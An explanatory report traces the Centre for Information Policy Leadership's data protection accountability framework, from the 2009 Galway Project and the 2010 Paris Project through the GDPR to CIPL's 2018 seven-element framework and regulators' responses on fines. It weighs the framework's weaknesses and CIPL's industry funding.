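# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's accountability framework, from the Galway Project to AI governance

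## What CIPL is, and how the Galway Project defined accountability in 2009

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a privacy and data policy think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, with offices in Washington, Brussels and London. Much of its work concerns accountability, which in data protection means an organisation's duty to adopt measures that put the rules into practice and to be able to show that it has done so. A company that publishes a sound privacy policy but cannot show that its staff follow it has met only part of this duty. CIPL's accountability framework sets out what an organisation needs to meet all of it. The current version, from 2018, has seven elements, and CIPL has since applied it to artificial intelligence. The framework grew out of the Galway Project, a group of regulators, company privacy officers and academics who drew up a first list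 of five elements in 2009.

Leading companies and the law firm founded the think tank in 2001, according to CIPL's *Who We Are*, and member companies and the firm still fund it. CIPL (2018) reported 61 members. A July 2025 press release in the National Law Review put the number above 85. By August 2026, CIPL was counting more than 70 member companies and "project supporters" combined. CIPL's membership list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok and OpenAI, as well as banks, drug makers and the data broker Acxiom.

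CIPL's members are companies whose use of data the framework would govern, and they stand to gain if regulators accept it in place of more detailed rules. CIPL advertises membership as a "direct pathway to influence global data policy", but states that its papers do not represent the views of any single member or of the firm. People move between CIPL, its members and the regulators. Bojana Bellamy, who had taken part in the Galway Project for the consulting firm Accenture, became CIPL's president in 2013, and in 2025 CIPL hired an executive director from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). CIPL's papers are good evidence of what the framework requires. Their claims that it protects people or builds trust need a second source, because the organisations that would benefit pay for the papers.

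### Accountability before 2009

The principle is much older than CIPL. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted privacy guidelines with eight basic principles. One of them makes the "data controller", the body that decides what happens to the data, accountable for the measures that give effect to the other seven, which cover matters such as limits on collection, data quality and security. An explanatory memorandum gave the reason, which the OECD (2023) reprinted in later guidance: the controller decides about the processing and benefits from it, so it should not escape the duty by handing the work to an outside service bureau. The memorandum allowed for accountability under codes of conduct as well as accountability backed by legal sanctions. The guidelines do not define accountability.

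Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA, put accountability first among its ten principles and set out in more detail what it requires. An organisation must name a person who answers for its compliance and identify that person on request. It remains responsible for data it sends to a third party for processing, and must use a contract or other means to keep the protection comparable. It must also have procedures for protecting data and handling complaints, train its staff, and prepare information that explains its policies. Five years later, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) modelled its Privacy Framework on the OECD text and expressly applied the principle to transfers, making an organisation accountable when it passes data to someone else, at home or abroad.

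None of the three set out how a company should demonstrate accountability or how a regulator should measure it. PIPEDA came closest, since its accountability clause lists policies, training and complaint handling, but the clause does not provide for anyone to check them. CIPL's *Data Protection Accountability* (2009), the Galway Project's paper, started from this gap and dealt chiefly with data that cross borders. A customer might be speaking to a call centre on another continent, and much of the processing took place beyond the practical reach of the customer's home regulator. CIPL drew on a 2008 article by Daniel Weitzner, Tim Berners-Lee and colleagues, who argued that information policy relied too heavily on stopping data from escaping across boundaries and wanted to hold users of data accountable instead.

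### How the Galway Project worked

A small group of experts met in January 2009 to settle the scope of the inquiry and identify existing research and legal precedents. A larger group from ten countries discussed the resulting draft in April. (When Hunton announced the paper in November, it put the number of countries in the whole project at twelve.) The Irish Data Protection Commissioner's office hosted the meetings, and the OECD was a co-sponsor. CIPL acted as secretariat, and its staff wrote the text. A drafting committee oversaw them, and all the participants could comment before publication in October.

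The paper's appendix lists forty participants. Fourteen worked for regulators or other public agencies, including the French data protection authority (CNIL), the ICO, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Seventeen came from businesses, including Microsoft, Google, Intel, Oracle and Hewlett Packard. One of the seventeen represented TRUSTe, which ran a privacy seal programme and so had an interest in any scheme that relied on outside checkers. Four came from CIPL, three from universities and one from the OECD. Only one, Gus Hosein of Privacy International, came from a campaigning organisation, although Hunton wrote of "consumer advocates" in the plural.

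A note above the participants' names states that the list indicates participation only and "does not imply endorsement of the contents". CIPL also took sole responsibility for any errors. The OECD left out this caveat in 2023, when it wrote that the group had "reached consensus on the essential elements". The participants could have agreed on the five elements, without contradicting the note, even if they did not accept the argument around them. Still, the participation of fourteen officials is no evidence that their agencies approved of the result.

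### The five essential elements

The Galway Project's 2009 paper describes an accountable organisation as one that shows its "willingness and capacity to be both responsible and answerable" for what it does with data. To be accountable, an organisation must meet five conditions, which the paper calls the "essential elements".

**Commitment and policies.** The organisation adopts internal policies consistent with external criteria, meaning laws, generally accepted principles or industry best practices. The highest level of the organisation must approve these policies. Senior managers must be able to see how the whole organisation performs against its plans, and they are the first to check this. CIPL gave the example of global companies that base their policies on the EU's Data Protection Directive or the OECD Guidelines and have the board or executive committee review and endorse them. Because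 industry practice counts as an external criterion, companies can to some extent set the standards they are measured against, although they must still obey the applicable law.

**Mechanisms to put the policies into effect** include tools that help employees decide whether a use of data is appropriate, and training in how to use those tools. Both are mandatory for key staff who collect or deploy personal information. Some organisations' programmes already included privacy impact assessments, which are documented reviews of the risks a planned use of data poses to people. Some had also automated parts of the process and spread responsibility for it across the business, while the privacy office remained in charge of compliance and oversight.

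**Internal oversight and external verification.** The organisation monitors whether its policies work throughout the life of the data, from collection to destruction. An independent entity should also verify periodically that the organisation meets the requirements. This entity may be a privacy enforcement agency or an accountability agent, which is a third party that reviews organisations and may handle complaints. The paper's example is seal programmes, which make such reviews a condition of taking part. The organisation's own internal audit department may also do the verification "where appropriate", provided that the auditors report to an entity independent of the part being audited. The findings can go to whoever inside the organisation is responsible for fixing the problems, and this element doesn't require the organisation to publish them, so a company could meet the external verification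 requirement without any outsider seeing the results.

**Transparency and individual participation.** People should be able to see the data, or at least the types of data, that an organisation holds, correct mistakes, and stop inappropriate collection or use. CIPL allowed exceptions for public policy reasons. The posted privacy notice remains central, and the paper suggests also using icons and videos to convey the main points. It assigns no separate checker to this element. Individuals can judge the notice for themselves, and in the United States the FTC can act against a company whose unfair or deceptive practices depart from the notice.

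**Remediation and external enforcement.** When an organisation's practices fail and someone is harmed, that person needs a way to seek redress. The first step is a named contact and a complaints process, and the organisation may add an outside dispute resolution service. The local legal authority has final oversight. The drafters had in mind financial and physical harm, embarrassment and damage to reputation. They conceded that the concept of harm needed more work, which is a weakness because this element applies only after harm has occurred.

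### Discretion in return for proof

Under the five elements, public policy sets the goals, and the organisation chooses how to meet them in a way that suits its business and technology. In return, it must be ready to show the proper authority, on request, that it is protecting data, even if no breach has occurred. CIPL saw a precedent in the US Safeguards Rule, which requires financial firms to secure customer information but does not specify exactly how. CIPL also argued that this discretion would save money for better uses. It gave the example of the duty to notify data protection authorities, which took up resources that could have gone into more effective protection.

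How much the public benefits from this exchange depends on what counts as proof. The paper refers to "measurable information protection goals" but gives no way to measure them. Most of the wording requires an organisation to demonstrate its capacity to achieve the goals, so the evidence it must provide is mainly of a programme rather than of the programme's results. A company can have trained staff, a board-approved policy and a clean audit, and still use data in ways that hurt people.

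The closest existing model was the EU's system of binding corporate rules, internal data rules that let a company group move personal data out of the EU once regulators have approved them. EU law normally made transfers depend on whether the destination country's laws and enforcement were adequate. Under binding corporate rules, the company instead applies the obligations of the place of collection wherever it processes the data. Regulators must examine whether the rules export European law and whether the company has the procedures to make them work. These rules cover only data that originate in the EU. CIPL wanted to extend the same logic much further, but it loosened the requirement for regulatory review. The Galway paper leaves open how often a regulator would examine an accountable company's programme, if at all.

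The exchange also moves the main burden of protection from the individual to the organisation. Much of US law relied on notice and consent, in which a company disclosed its policy and people decided whether to accept it. CIPL objected that this left each person to police the market by reading every company's policy, at a time when business models and chains of vendors had become too complicated for most people to follow. Cullen, writing for Microsoft, which had contributed to the paper, made the same case in *Peter Cullen on Privacy Accountability*. He wrote that organisations were using a single piece of information for dozens of purposes, some of which nobody had anticipated when it was collected. On this view, a company should use data responsibly whether or not the person has agreed to a particular use.

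Consumer advocates worried that individuals would lose the ability to decide what happens to their information. The paper responded that accountability does not replace consent or existing law. A company should offer individuals a choice and act on it where consent is feasible, but must make a disciplined decision of its own where consent is "impossible or highly impractical".

This addresses only part of the worry, because the paper does not specify who decides that consent is impractical. PIPEDA gives examples of when an organisation may do without consent, such as when it is investigating fraud or when a person is seriously ill. The Galway paper has no such list, and the company that wants to use the data would ordinarily make the decision. The reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that neither notice and consent nor direct regulatory oversight can guarantee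 privacy any longer. If that is right, privacy depends heavily on how good the remaining checks are.

### What the paper left open

CIPL called the paper "a document for discussion" and listed five unresolved policy questions. One was how accountability would fit into existing legal regimes. Legislators might have to recognize companies' internal rules in law and give authorities the right to inspect a company's practices against the five elements.

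Two of the questions concerned third-party reviewers, known as accountability agents. Regulators had limited resources, so the drafters expected agents to do much of the reviewing, but nobody had yet defined who could act as one or how much authority they would have. Agents would also have to cover their costs with fees that the full range of organisations could afford, and avoid disrupting the businesses they reviewed. The paper does not discuss the conflict of interest that arises when an agent depends on fees from the companies it reviews. It treats credibility as a separate problem. The drafters admitted that judging an entire privacy programme is "a somewhat subjective analysis", and for data to move freely a regulator would have to trust the judgement of agents and of enforcement bodies in other countries. They proposed that businesses, governments, experts and advocates develop the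 criteria for agents together.

How to measure accountability was also unresolved. A multinational's policies will rarely match the law of each country where it operates line by line, so regulators would need a way to decide whether the programme as a whole was good enough. Cullen also singled out measurement and enforcement as needing much more thought.

The last question was cost, because an assessment that a large company can afford may be an undue burden on a small one. The drafters suggested adapting the elements for smaller firms in a way that "does not dilute them", but did not say which parts could change. In early November 2009, at the privacy commissioners' conference in Madrid, CIPL announced a second phase of the work, which produced a list of nine programme components the following year.

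## The Paris Project and the spread of accountability into law, 2010 to 2017

The Galway paper described an accountable organisation but gave regulators no method for examining one. CIPL therefore convened a larger group in Paris in March and June 2010 to work on how organisations demonstrate accountability and how regulators measure it. The CNIL facilitated both meetings. CIPL again acted as secretariat, and in October it published the results as *Demonstrating and Measuring Accountability* (2010).

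CIPL later reprinted the paper in *Accountability*, a compendium for stakeholders. The list of participants grew from 40 names to 63. Twenty-seven worked for privacy regulators in 12 countries or for the office of the European Data Protection Supervisor. Privacy International sent two people this time. As in Galway, there was a note that taking part did not imply endorsement.

The project's aim had also widened beyond cross-border transfers. In December 2009 the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, proposed making accountability a principle of EU data protection law as a whole. CIPL wrote that this European debate prompted the project to look at everything an organisation does with personal data.

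The Paris paper proposed a basic level of accountability for every organisation. Some would choose to prove more than the minimum in return for a benefit, such as permission to send data abroad or relief from registering their processing with a regulator. CIPL expected regulators to gain too, because they could spend less time on routine filings and more on "irresponsible actors in the marketplace".

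### The nine common fundamentals

The paper centres on a list of nine "common fundamentals", the programme components that an organisation should be ready to show a regulator.

Four of them concern setting up the programme. The organisation needs binding written policies that reflect the law and industry standards, and a privacy leader who reports to top management. It needs enough trained staff, and many companies had found it best to place responsibility in local units as well as a central office. It must also keep employees and on-site contractors up to date on their obligations.

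Two more concern risk. The organisation must assess and reduce the privacy risks of new products, technologies and business models, for example by using privacy impact assessments. It should be able to show which criteria it used, how it reached its decisions, and that its response was "appropriate and effective". This last requirement goes further than most of the Galway text, because it covers whether a measure worked as well as whether it existed. The organisation must also review the whole programme periodically. The results should go to people who oversee the programme and are outside the reviewing group, though they may work for the same company.

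The remaining three apply when something goes wrong. The organisation needs procedures for handling breaches and complaints. It must discipline staff who break the rules, if necessary by dismissing them. It must also offer redress to people whose privacy it has put at risk. This is broader than Galway's remediation element, which applied only once a person had suffered harm.

An organisation does not have to adopt all nine, but decides, consistently with external criteria, which to implement and whether to add others. A company that holds sensitive data and uses many outside processors may need a different set from one that holds little important data. This flexibility makes the list usable by small firms, but it makes accountability harder to measure, since two companies with quite different programmes could both call themselves accountable.

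### How regulators would measure a programme

Under the Paris proposal, regulators would not normally review most organisations at all. Every organisation would have to stand ready to demonstrate its programme, but formal measurement was mainly for those that wanted a benefit in return. The paper sets out five stages, which need not happen in order:

1. The organisation sets up its procedures, analyses its risks and documents the work. It may consult the regulator or a recognised accountability agent.
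2. It certifies itself as meeting the requirements.
3. The regulator or agent reviews the filing and gives "some form of acceptance".
4. The regulator or agent hears complaints from individuals and carries out spot checks.
5. Regulators, agents, trade associations and government agencies teach organisations what accountability demands and how they benefit from it.

The scheme's rigour depends on how closely filings are read and how often spot checks are made, because raising awareness does not measure anyone's programme. CIPL left the method of selecting organisations for spot checks to later work.

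The paper distinguishes certification from validation. Certification is a decision by a regulator or agent to accept an organisation's practices. Validation is the testing that supports this decision, which checks whether the parts of the programme exist, cover the right areas of the business, and work. An audit is one form of validation. The participants looked at examples that ranged from binding corporate rules, the most demanding, to Canadian law, which required accountability but made no provision for validation. They did not decide how much validation was enough, so a programme could be called "certified" after months of testing by an auditor or after an official had read a form.

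They also did not settle when a review should take place. A regulator could examine a programme before or as it starts, or could let the organisation certify itself and step in only after a breach or other serious problem. Prior review can catch a bad programme before it affects anyone, but it costs both the regulator and the organisation more. CIPL suggested that organisations seeking the highest level of certification might undergo prior review, and noted that the Canadian regulator relied mainly on complaints after the event.

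### The Working Party's ten measures

The European regulators in the Article 29 Working Party published *Opinion 3/2010 on the principle of accountability* (2010) on 13 July 2010, between the second Paris meeting and the Paris paper. The opinion advised the European Commission on how to revise the 1995 Data Protection Directive. The regulators complained that organisations often failed to turn legal principles into concrete internal practice. They drafted an article that would require a controller to take appropriate and effective measures to comply with the Directive, and to demonstrate to the regulator, on request, that it had done so.

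The draft article did not specify the measures, but the Opinion gave ten examples. Most of them correspond to something in the Paris list.

| Paris Project, October 2010 | Closest measure in Opinion 3/2010, July 2010 |
|---|---|
| Policies | Written, binding policies, available to the people whose data the organisation holds |
| Executive oversight | Appointment of a data protection officer and others with responsibility |
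| Staffing and delegation | The same appointments, with sufficient resources |
| Education and awareness | Training for staff, including IT managers and heads of business units |
| Ongoing risk assessment and mitigation | Internal review before new processing; privacy impact assessments in specific circumstances |
| Programme review and validation | Verification that the measures work in practice, for example by audit |
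| Event management and complaint handling | Internal complaints mechanism; procedures for managing and reporting security breaches |
| Internal enforcement | None |
| Redress | None beyond complaint handling |
| None | Inventory of all data processing operations |
| None as a separate item | Procedures for access, correction and deletion requests |

The inventory is a significant difference because a company that does not know what data it processes cannot reliably assess the risks, and a regulator cannot tell what the company has left out. The Working Party, however, had no item on disciplining staff or compensating the people affected, although it expected national authorities to punish failures.

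Both texts let organisations tailor their measures to their circumstances, but the Working Party was firmer about the consequences. A good programme would not create a legal presumption of compliance, because a company could verify all its measures and still do wrong. Regulators could take the programme into account when setting a penalty, and could act against a company solely for failing to produce its evidence on request. The Working Party also expected regulators to do more of their work after processing had started than before, which came closer to settling the question of timing than the Paris group had.

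The two groups disagreed most sharply about the effects of competition. CIPL hoped that voluntary schemes would start a "race to the top", in which early adopters won the confidence of regulators and others followed. The Working Party saw "a tendency towards the bottom" in the certification of goods, since certifiers that compete on price may relax their procedures. It concluded that the law should set conditions for certification services and that regulators should help certify the certifiers. The Paris paper repeated that agents should be affordable and commercially viable, but did not address the pressure to relax procedures.

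### The project after Paris

CIPL continued the project for three more years, with the Spanish and later the Polish data protection authorities among its facilitators. The same mix of regulators, companies, academics and civil society produced the third-phase paper, *Accountability* (2011). According to *Organizational Accountability*, CIPL's account of the project's phases, the group spent 2011 on how accountability would work across a whole market and when an organisation might seek formal recognition. In 2012 it set out to develop a tool for organisations to evaluate their own programmes and demonstrate them to regulators. The 2013 phase dealt with risk and with settings such as the public cloud and mobile services.

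A separate non-profit, the Information Accountability Foundation, continued related work. It told the US government that its purposes were research and education, which it pursued by consulting regulators, companies and civil society on "accountability-based information governance" (Information Accountability Foundation, 2018).

### How accountability entered guidelines and law

The OECD revised its privacy guidelines in 2013 and added a part on implementing accountability. This part called for a "privacy management programme". The OECD later explained that such a programme covers all the personal data under an organisation's control and includes internal oversight, safeguards based on a risk assessment, plans for incidents and inquiries, and periodic reassessment. The organisation should be able to demonstrate the programme to others, including the regulator.

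The phrase had appeared a year earlier in *Getting Accountability Right with a Privacy Management Program*, a 2012 guide published by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and her provincial counterparts. The guide defined the goal as "a demonstrable capacity to comply, at a minimum, with applicable privacy laws". Hong Kong's privacy commissioner also issued a best practice guide to privacy management programmes.

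In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Directive. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them. Article 24 requires the controller to take appropriate technical and organisational measures, scaled to the nature of the processing and the risks to people, and to review and update them where necessary. The Working Party's draft would have required controllers to demonstrate that they had taken suitable measures, whereas Article 5(2) requires them to demonstrate that they follow the principles themselves, so a file of policies and training records is not sufficient proof.

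An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called CIPL's work "pioneering" and argued that developments such as the Canadian and Hong Kong guides and the Working Party's Opinion had "validated" it. These developments show that regulators reached similar conclusions, but the evidence on whether CIPL's work influenced them differs from case to case.

The best-documented route is through the Opinion, which the OECD credits with inspiring the GDPR's accountability principle. Officials from eight national authorities with seats on the Working Party had been in Paris, as had the European Data Protection Supervisor, Peter Hustinx. The Working Party mentioned CIPL's project in a footnote but did not credit CIPL there with any of the ten measures. It cited older precedents, including the 1980 guidelines, Canadian law and binding corporate rules. It also reprinted a list of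 proactive measures from the Madrid Resolution, which data protection commissioners had adopted in 2009 and which already included privacy officers, training, audits and impact assessments. The Opinion came out before the Paris paper, which cites it, so the similarity between their lists of measures does not show that the regulators copied CIPL's finished text. People who attended both sets of discussions probably carried ideas in each direction.

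The OECD had contact with CIPL, but there is less evidence that it borrowed CIPL's ideas. It co-sponsored the Galway Project, and one of its staff took part in both phases. Its 2023 guidance describes the project in a history of the accountability principle, but that history does not trace the privacy management programme to CIPL. Canada's privacy commissioner, Jennifer Stoddart, and two colleagues joined the Paris discussions, but PIPEDA's accountability clause already gave them a basis for a guide, and CIPL had drawn on the same law. Nobody from Hong Kong's regulator is on either list of participants. Hong Kong's guide shares its central term with Canada's, so Canada is a more likely source than Paris.

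These laws also had a common inheritance. Bennett (2012), in *The Accountability Approach to Privacy and Data Protection*, observed that accountability had always been a central principle of these laws, and that at one level there was "nothing new". Bennett and Raab (2018), in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"*, found that the types of tool used to regulate privacy had stayed remarkably stable since their survey some fifteen years before, while the reasons people gave for using them had shifted towards accountability, risk and ethics. On this reading, CIPL's project helped supply a vocabulary for practices that were already spreading.

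APEC went furthest in using outside agents. Under its Cross-Border Privacy Rules, approved accountability agents certify companies, much as the Paris group had imagined. Bennett and Raab counted four participating economies: the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico. They also reported that critics suspected the system served to undermine the EU's stronger legal enforcement.

### Internal programmes and outside judgement

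Scholars raised a more basic objection, that a company can run an excellent privacy programme and still answer to nobody. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. As a virtue, it means being open, fair and responsible. As a mechanism, it is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens argued, the actor is only providing information. Bovens was writing mainly about public bodies, but the distinction applies equally to companies.

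In *The Meaning of 'Accountability' in the Information Privacy Context*, written while the project was still under way, Raab (2021) applied a similar test to the Galway and Paris papers. In the weakest sense of accountability, an organisation reports on what it has done. In a stronger sense, its audience can also question the report and offer a rival version. In the strongest sense, the audience can also impose sanctions, either for what the organisation did or for a poor account of it.

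Raab compared data protection with a company's annual report. Shareholders receive the report at fixed times, independent auditors check the finances against agreed conventions, and critics can use the same figures to give a different account. Organisations that process personal data had no comparable routine. Raab found 30 uses of "demonstrate" in the ten substantive pages of the Paris paper, but little explanation of what a demonstration would contain. The passage on risk assessment came closest to explaining it, because it asked organisations to disclose their criteria and decisions. Raab thought self-certification fell far short of a full account.

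The Paris text on redress largely supports this. Each organisation designs its own redress mechanism to suit its character, its data and how it uses them. Industry groups may offer an alternative, and CIPL wanted regulators and civil society to help write guidance. Still, a company may end up judging complaints against itself. "Internal enforcement" means that the company sanctions its staff, which does nothing to make the company itself answerable.

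The paper does better on external enforcement. An organisation that seeks certification submits to a regulator or agent, which can examine its filing, hear complaints and make spot checks. This regulator or agent is a forum in Bovens's sense, except that the paper does not specify what happens to an organisation that fails a check, or even whether it loses its certification. Oversight of organisations that never seek certification depends on whatever powers the local regulator already has. CIPL could fairly reply that it never meant accountability to replace the law. An active and well-funded regulator can use the evidence from a company's programme to judge whether the company has complied with the law. The objection is therefore strongest where a company uses its programme to obtain relief from regulation. Bennett, whom Raab cites, similarly held that transfers abroad required both accountability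 and a judgement that the destination's protection was adequate.

In principle, the GDPR fills much of the gap, since a regulator can demand proof of compliance and punish its absence. But Article 5(2) does not oblige a company to publish that proof, so the public has to rely on the regulator's judgement. Raab argued that regulators and accountability agents should therefore be accountable to the public themselves. If a company adopts only some of the nine fundamentals and a certifier approves the selection, the reasons and evidence for both decisions should be open to challenge, but the Paris paper contains no procedure for challenging them.

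## The seven-element framework and the case for rewarding it, 2018 to 2024

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 but left organisations to work out much of what a good programme should contain. On 23 July, CIPL released two papers. *The Case for Accountability* (2018) set out CIPL's seven-element framework, and *Incentivising Accountability* (2018) argued that regulators and lawmakers should reward organisations for adopting it. CIPL wanted authorities to read the GDPR's accountability duty in line with a meaning it considered "already well established and understood globally".

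### The seven elements

The first paper contains a table of the measures each element requires of an organisation (CIPL, 2018). Most of these measures have a counterpart in the GDPR. The city of San José in California later reproduced the table.

*Leadership and oversight.* Senior and middle managers must support the programme, and the organisation must appoint people to run it and report to senior management and the board. Article 37 of the GDPR requires only some organisations to have a data protection officer, such as public authorities and companies whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale. Organisation charts, job descriptions and the officer's reports to the board would show that these arrangements exist.

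*Risk assessment.* The organisation must reassess its whole programme as its business, the technology and the law change. For each product, service or project, it must also identify and reduce the risks to individuals and to itself. After a data breach, it must assess the danger to the people affected and notify whoever needs to be told. The matching duty, in Article 35, is to carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. A completed assessment records the organisation's reasoning, but a regulator would also need to see what the organisation changed as a result.

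*Policies and procedures.* Written policies must reflect the law, industry standards and the organisation's own values, and staff need procedures for applying them, including on fairness and ethics. Article 24 calls for data protection policies where they are proportionate, Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems, and Article 30 requires most of them to keep a record of their processing. The evidence would be the policies, the processing record and the contracts with outside processors.

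*Transparency.* People should be able to easily learn about the programme, their rights, and the benefits or risks of the processing, for example through privacy notices or online dashboards. The organisation should also explain its programme to regulators. Articles 12 to 14 govern what it must tell individuals. Privacy notices are public, so outsiders can check part of the evidence for this element without asking the organisation.

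*Training and awareness.* Employees, contractors and others who handle the data need ongoing training. The GDPR has no general article on staff training, but Article 39 requires data protection officers to monitor it. Attendance records are easy to produce but do not show whether people learned the material.

Under the monitoring and verification element, the organisation checks that staff follow the programme and carries out regular self-assessments and internal audits. "In some instances" it also obtains an external audit or certification. Article 24 requires organisations to review their measures, and Article 32 requires them to test security regularly. The main evidence would be audit reports and proof that the organisation fixed the problems the auditors found.

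*Response and enforcement.* The organisation must have procedures for handling inquiries, complaints, data breaches and violations of internal rules. It acts against internal violations and cooperates with certifiers and regulators. GDPR Articles 33 and 34 govern breach reporting, and Articles 15 to 22 give individuals rights such as access and deletion. A breach log, complaint files and disciplinary records would show how the procedures work in practice.

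### What changed from the earlier lists

| CIPL Accountability Framework, 2018 | Galway elements, 2009 | Paris fundamentals, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and oversight | Commitment and policies | Executive oversight; staffing and delegation |
| Risk assessment | No separate element | Ongoing risk assessment and mitigation; part of programme review |
| Policies and procedures | Commitment and policies; mechanisms to put them into effect | Policies |
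| Transparency | Transparency and individual participation | No separate item |
| Training and awareness | Mechanisms to put policies into effect | Education and awareness |
| Monitoring and verification | Internal oversight and external verification | Programme review and validation |
| Response and enforcement | Remediation and external enforcement | Event management and complaint handling; internal enforcement; redress |

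Risk assessment gained the most prominence, going from a passing mention in the Galway paper to an element of its own. In a July 2019 Q&A, CIPL (2019) went further and argued that any effective privacy law must be based on risk. Companies would weigh the possible harm to individuals against the benefits of using the data, and spend most on protection where the risk was highest. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it has the company estimate harm that would fall mainly on other people and weigh it against benefits it would partly receive itself.

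The 2018 framework provides less for individual participation than the Galway paper did. The Galway paper called for access and correction, but the 2018 table covers only informing people of their rights and responding to their inquiries and complaints. This matters little in the EU, where the GDPR grants access and correction directly, but in a country without such a law, the framework no longer provides them.

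The Galway paper had already loosened external verification by accepting some internal audits. It weakened further in 2018, when the regular checks were internal and the external ones occasional. Redress, a separate item in the Paris list, does not appear in the 2018 table. The 2019 questions and answers mention "redress plans", but under monitoring.

The standard for judging a programme also changed. In the Galway Project, a company's policies had to be consistent with external criteria. CIPL wrote in 2018 that an organisation could base accountability on a law, another external standard, or its internal policies. Under that wording, a company not covered by any privacy law could call itself accountable for following rules it wrote itself.

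### The ICO's attempt to define evidence

In late 2019 the ICO consulted on a toolkit to help organisations demonstrate their compliance. It proposed twelve categories, and for each the toolkit would list the ICO's expectations and some "indicators of effectiveness", drawn from its audits and investigations. In the worked example, on management structures, most of the indicators were documents, such as organisation charts, job descriptions and minutes of meetings. A few related more directly to practice, including evidence that managers took the data protection officer's advice into account and that staff understood their responsibilities.

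In its response, CIPL (2019) welcomed this format but found twelve categories too many, and offered its own wheel as a basis. It asked for separate categories for risk assessment and training, and wanted to merge seven of the ICO's categories into one for policies and procedures. The merger would have left no separate category for "lawful basis", which concerns whether an organisation has a legal ground for using the data.

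CIPL also asked the ICO not to presume that a company was breaking the law because it had ignored some of the examples, provided that its protection was effective and suited to the risk. It pointed out that a company whose business relies on high-risk data needs more frequent oversight meetings than a traditional shop. This approach is fair to small firms, but it leaves the regulator without a fixed standard for deciding what counts as "effective".

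### The case for incentives

CIPL's second paper depends on the idea that accountability is a spectrum. The lower end is what the law requires, and the higher levels are measures an organisation takes voluntarily, such as reporting breaches when it does not have to, giving people additional rights, or joining a certification scheme.

*The role of DPAs in incentivizing accountability*, an IAPP article supporting the two papers, argued that the threat of enforcement mostly secures basic compliance. Going further takes money and staff time. Some companies will do it because customers and business partners value a good programme, but many will stop at the minimum, even though individuals and regulators would benefit if they did more. Because the company bears the full cost and receives only part of the benefit, the article argued, data protection authorities should make up some of the difference.

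The argument is sound if the voluntary measures protect people. CIPL listed "real and more effective protection" among the benefits, but its summary of the two papers contains no measurements to support this. CIPL also argued that authorities should encourage legally required measures, not just voluntary ones, instead of relying on the threat of sanctions alone.

Leniency is first on CIPL's list of incentives. A regulator would consider a company's programme when deciding whether to investigate and how large a fine to impose, and would make allowances for an employee's mistake if the company had taken reasonable precautions. The more of the seven elements a company could demonstrate, the more credit it would receive. CIPL also proposed that regulators publicly recognise the best organisations, advise companies on new technology, help to fund research into accountability tools, and accept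 formal schemes such as binding corporate rules as grounds for sending data abroad. It acknowledged that some of these incentives already existed.

The most ambitious proposal was to treat demonstrated accountability as a "licence to operate". A regulator could treat it as one reason to allow wider use of data for research and social good, or to make it easier to use data for machine learning and automated decisions. CIPL reasoned that the risk assessments and controls in a company's accountability programme would keep such uses safe. This incentive carries more risk for the public than a reduced fine, because a regulator sets a fine after examining what went wrong but would allow the wider use before anyone knew whether the programme protected people in the new setting. CIPL said it did not intend its incentives to weaken regulators' powers, and a regulator could presumably withdraw its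 approval, but by then the company would already have used the data.

### How regulators responded

In 2020 CIPL and Christopher Hodges, an Oxford law professor and prominent critic of the theory that penalties deter companies, surveyed data protection authorities around the world about their enforcement practice. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2021), most authorities considered demonstrated accountability as a mitigating factor "to some extent", but they differed in how they did so and were not open enough about it. Regulators described their own decisions in the survey, which is weaker evidence than a count of the fines they reduced.

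The EU's regulators gave accountability less weight than CIPL had hoped. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which had succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, consulted on draft guidelines for calculating fines. CIPL (2022) complained that the draft contained little about accountability. It compared two organisations that commit similar violations with similar effects, only one of which runs a stringent accountability programme. CIPL thought that organisation should receive a smaller fine, or perhaps none, because it had tried in good faith to obey the law. CIPL added that if past violations can increase a fine, a strong programme should be able to reduce one.

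In the same submission, CIPL opposed using a company's worldwide turnover as the starting point for a fine. It cited a court in Bonn that had cut a fine from €9.55 million to €900,000, and argued that a turnover-based method treats minor violations by large companies too harshly and serious ones by small companies too leniently. The point has merit, but many of CIPL's members are very large companies that would benefit from the change.

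The UK regulator, the ICO, gave the most direct answer on whether accountability should earn a company credit. Under its *Data Protection Fining Guidance* (2024), the ICO considers how far a company did what could be expected of it, given its size, its resources and the nature of its processing. Because the law already requires accountability, the ICO will usually treat a company's degree of responsibility as an aggravating factor or, "at best, a neutral factor". It will count this in the company's favour only if the company shows that it went "over and above its obligations". The ICO had proposed the same wording in its consultation draft. The ICO also gives no credit for a clean record, ordinary cooperation or breach reports required by law.

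CIPL and the ICO would both give credit for measures beyond the law, but CIPL would also reward a company for a good attempt at meeting its legal duties. The ICO's position is easier to defend, because a discount for doing what the law requires would lower the penalty for breaking it. CIPL's two organisations are still not quite in the same position under the ICO's rules, because the ICO considers missing policies and untrained staff when it decides whether a company was negligent, and a company with a working programme may avoid that finding.

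The ICO can also use a company's programme against it. It may regard a violation as intentional if the company processes data "with disregard for its existing internal policies", and it may treat failure to meet the terms of a relevant certification as an aggravating factor.

CIPL continued to press for a different style of regulation. Its adviser Richard Thomas, the UK's Information Commissioner from 2002 to 2009, argued that fines alone do little to change behaviour. In *Getting the Best Outcomes*, Thomas (2024) ranked education and engagement first among a regulator's tasks, enforcement second and individual complaints last. He proposed that regulators help organisations that want to comply and save tough penalties for deliberate or repeated wrongdoing. He drew his evidence mostly from fields such as aviation and workplace safety, and acknowledged that research on effective regulation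 had "largely bypassed" data protection.

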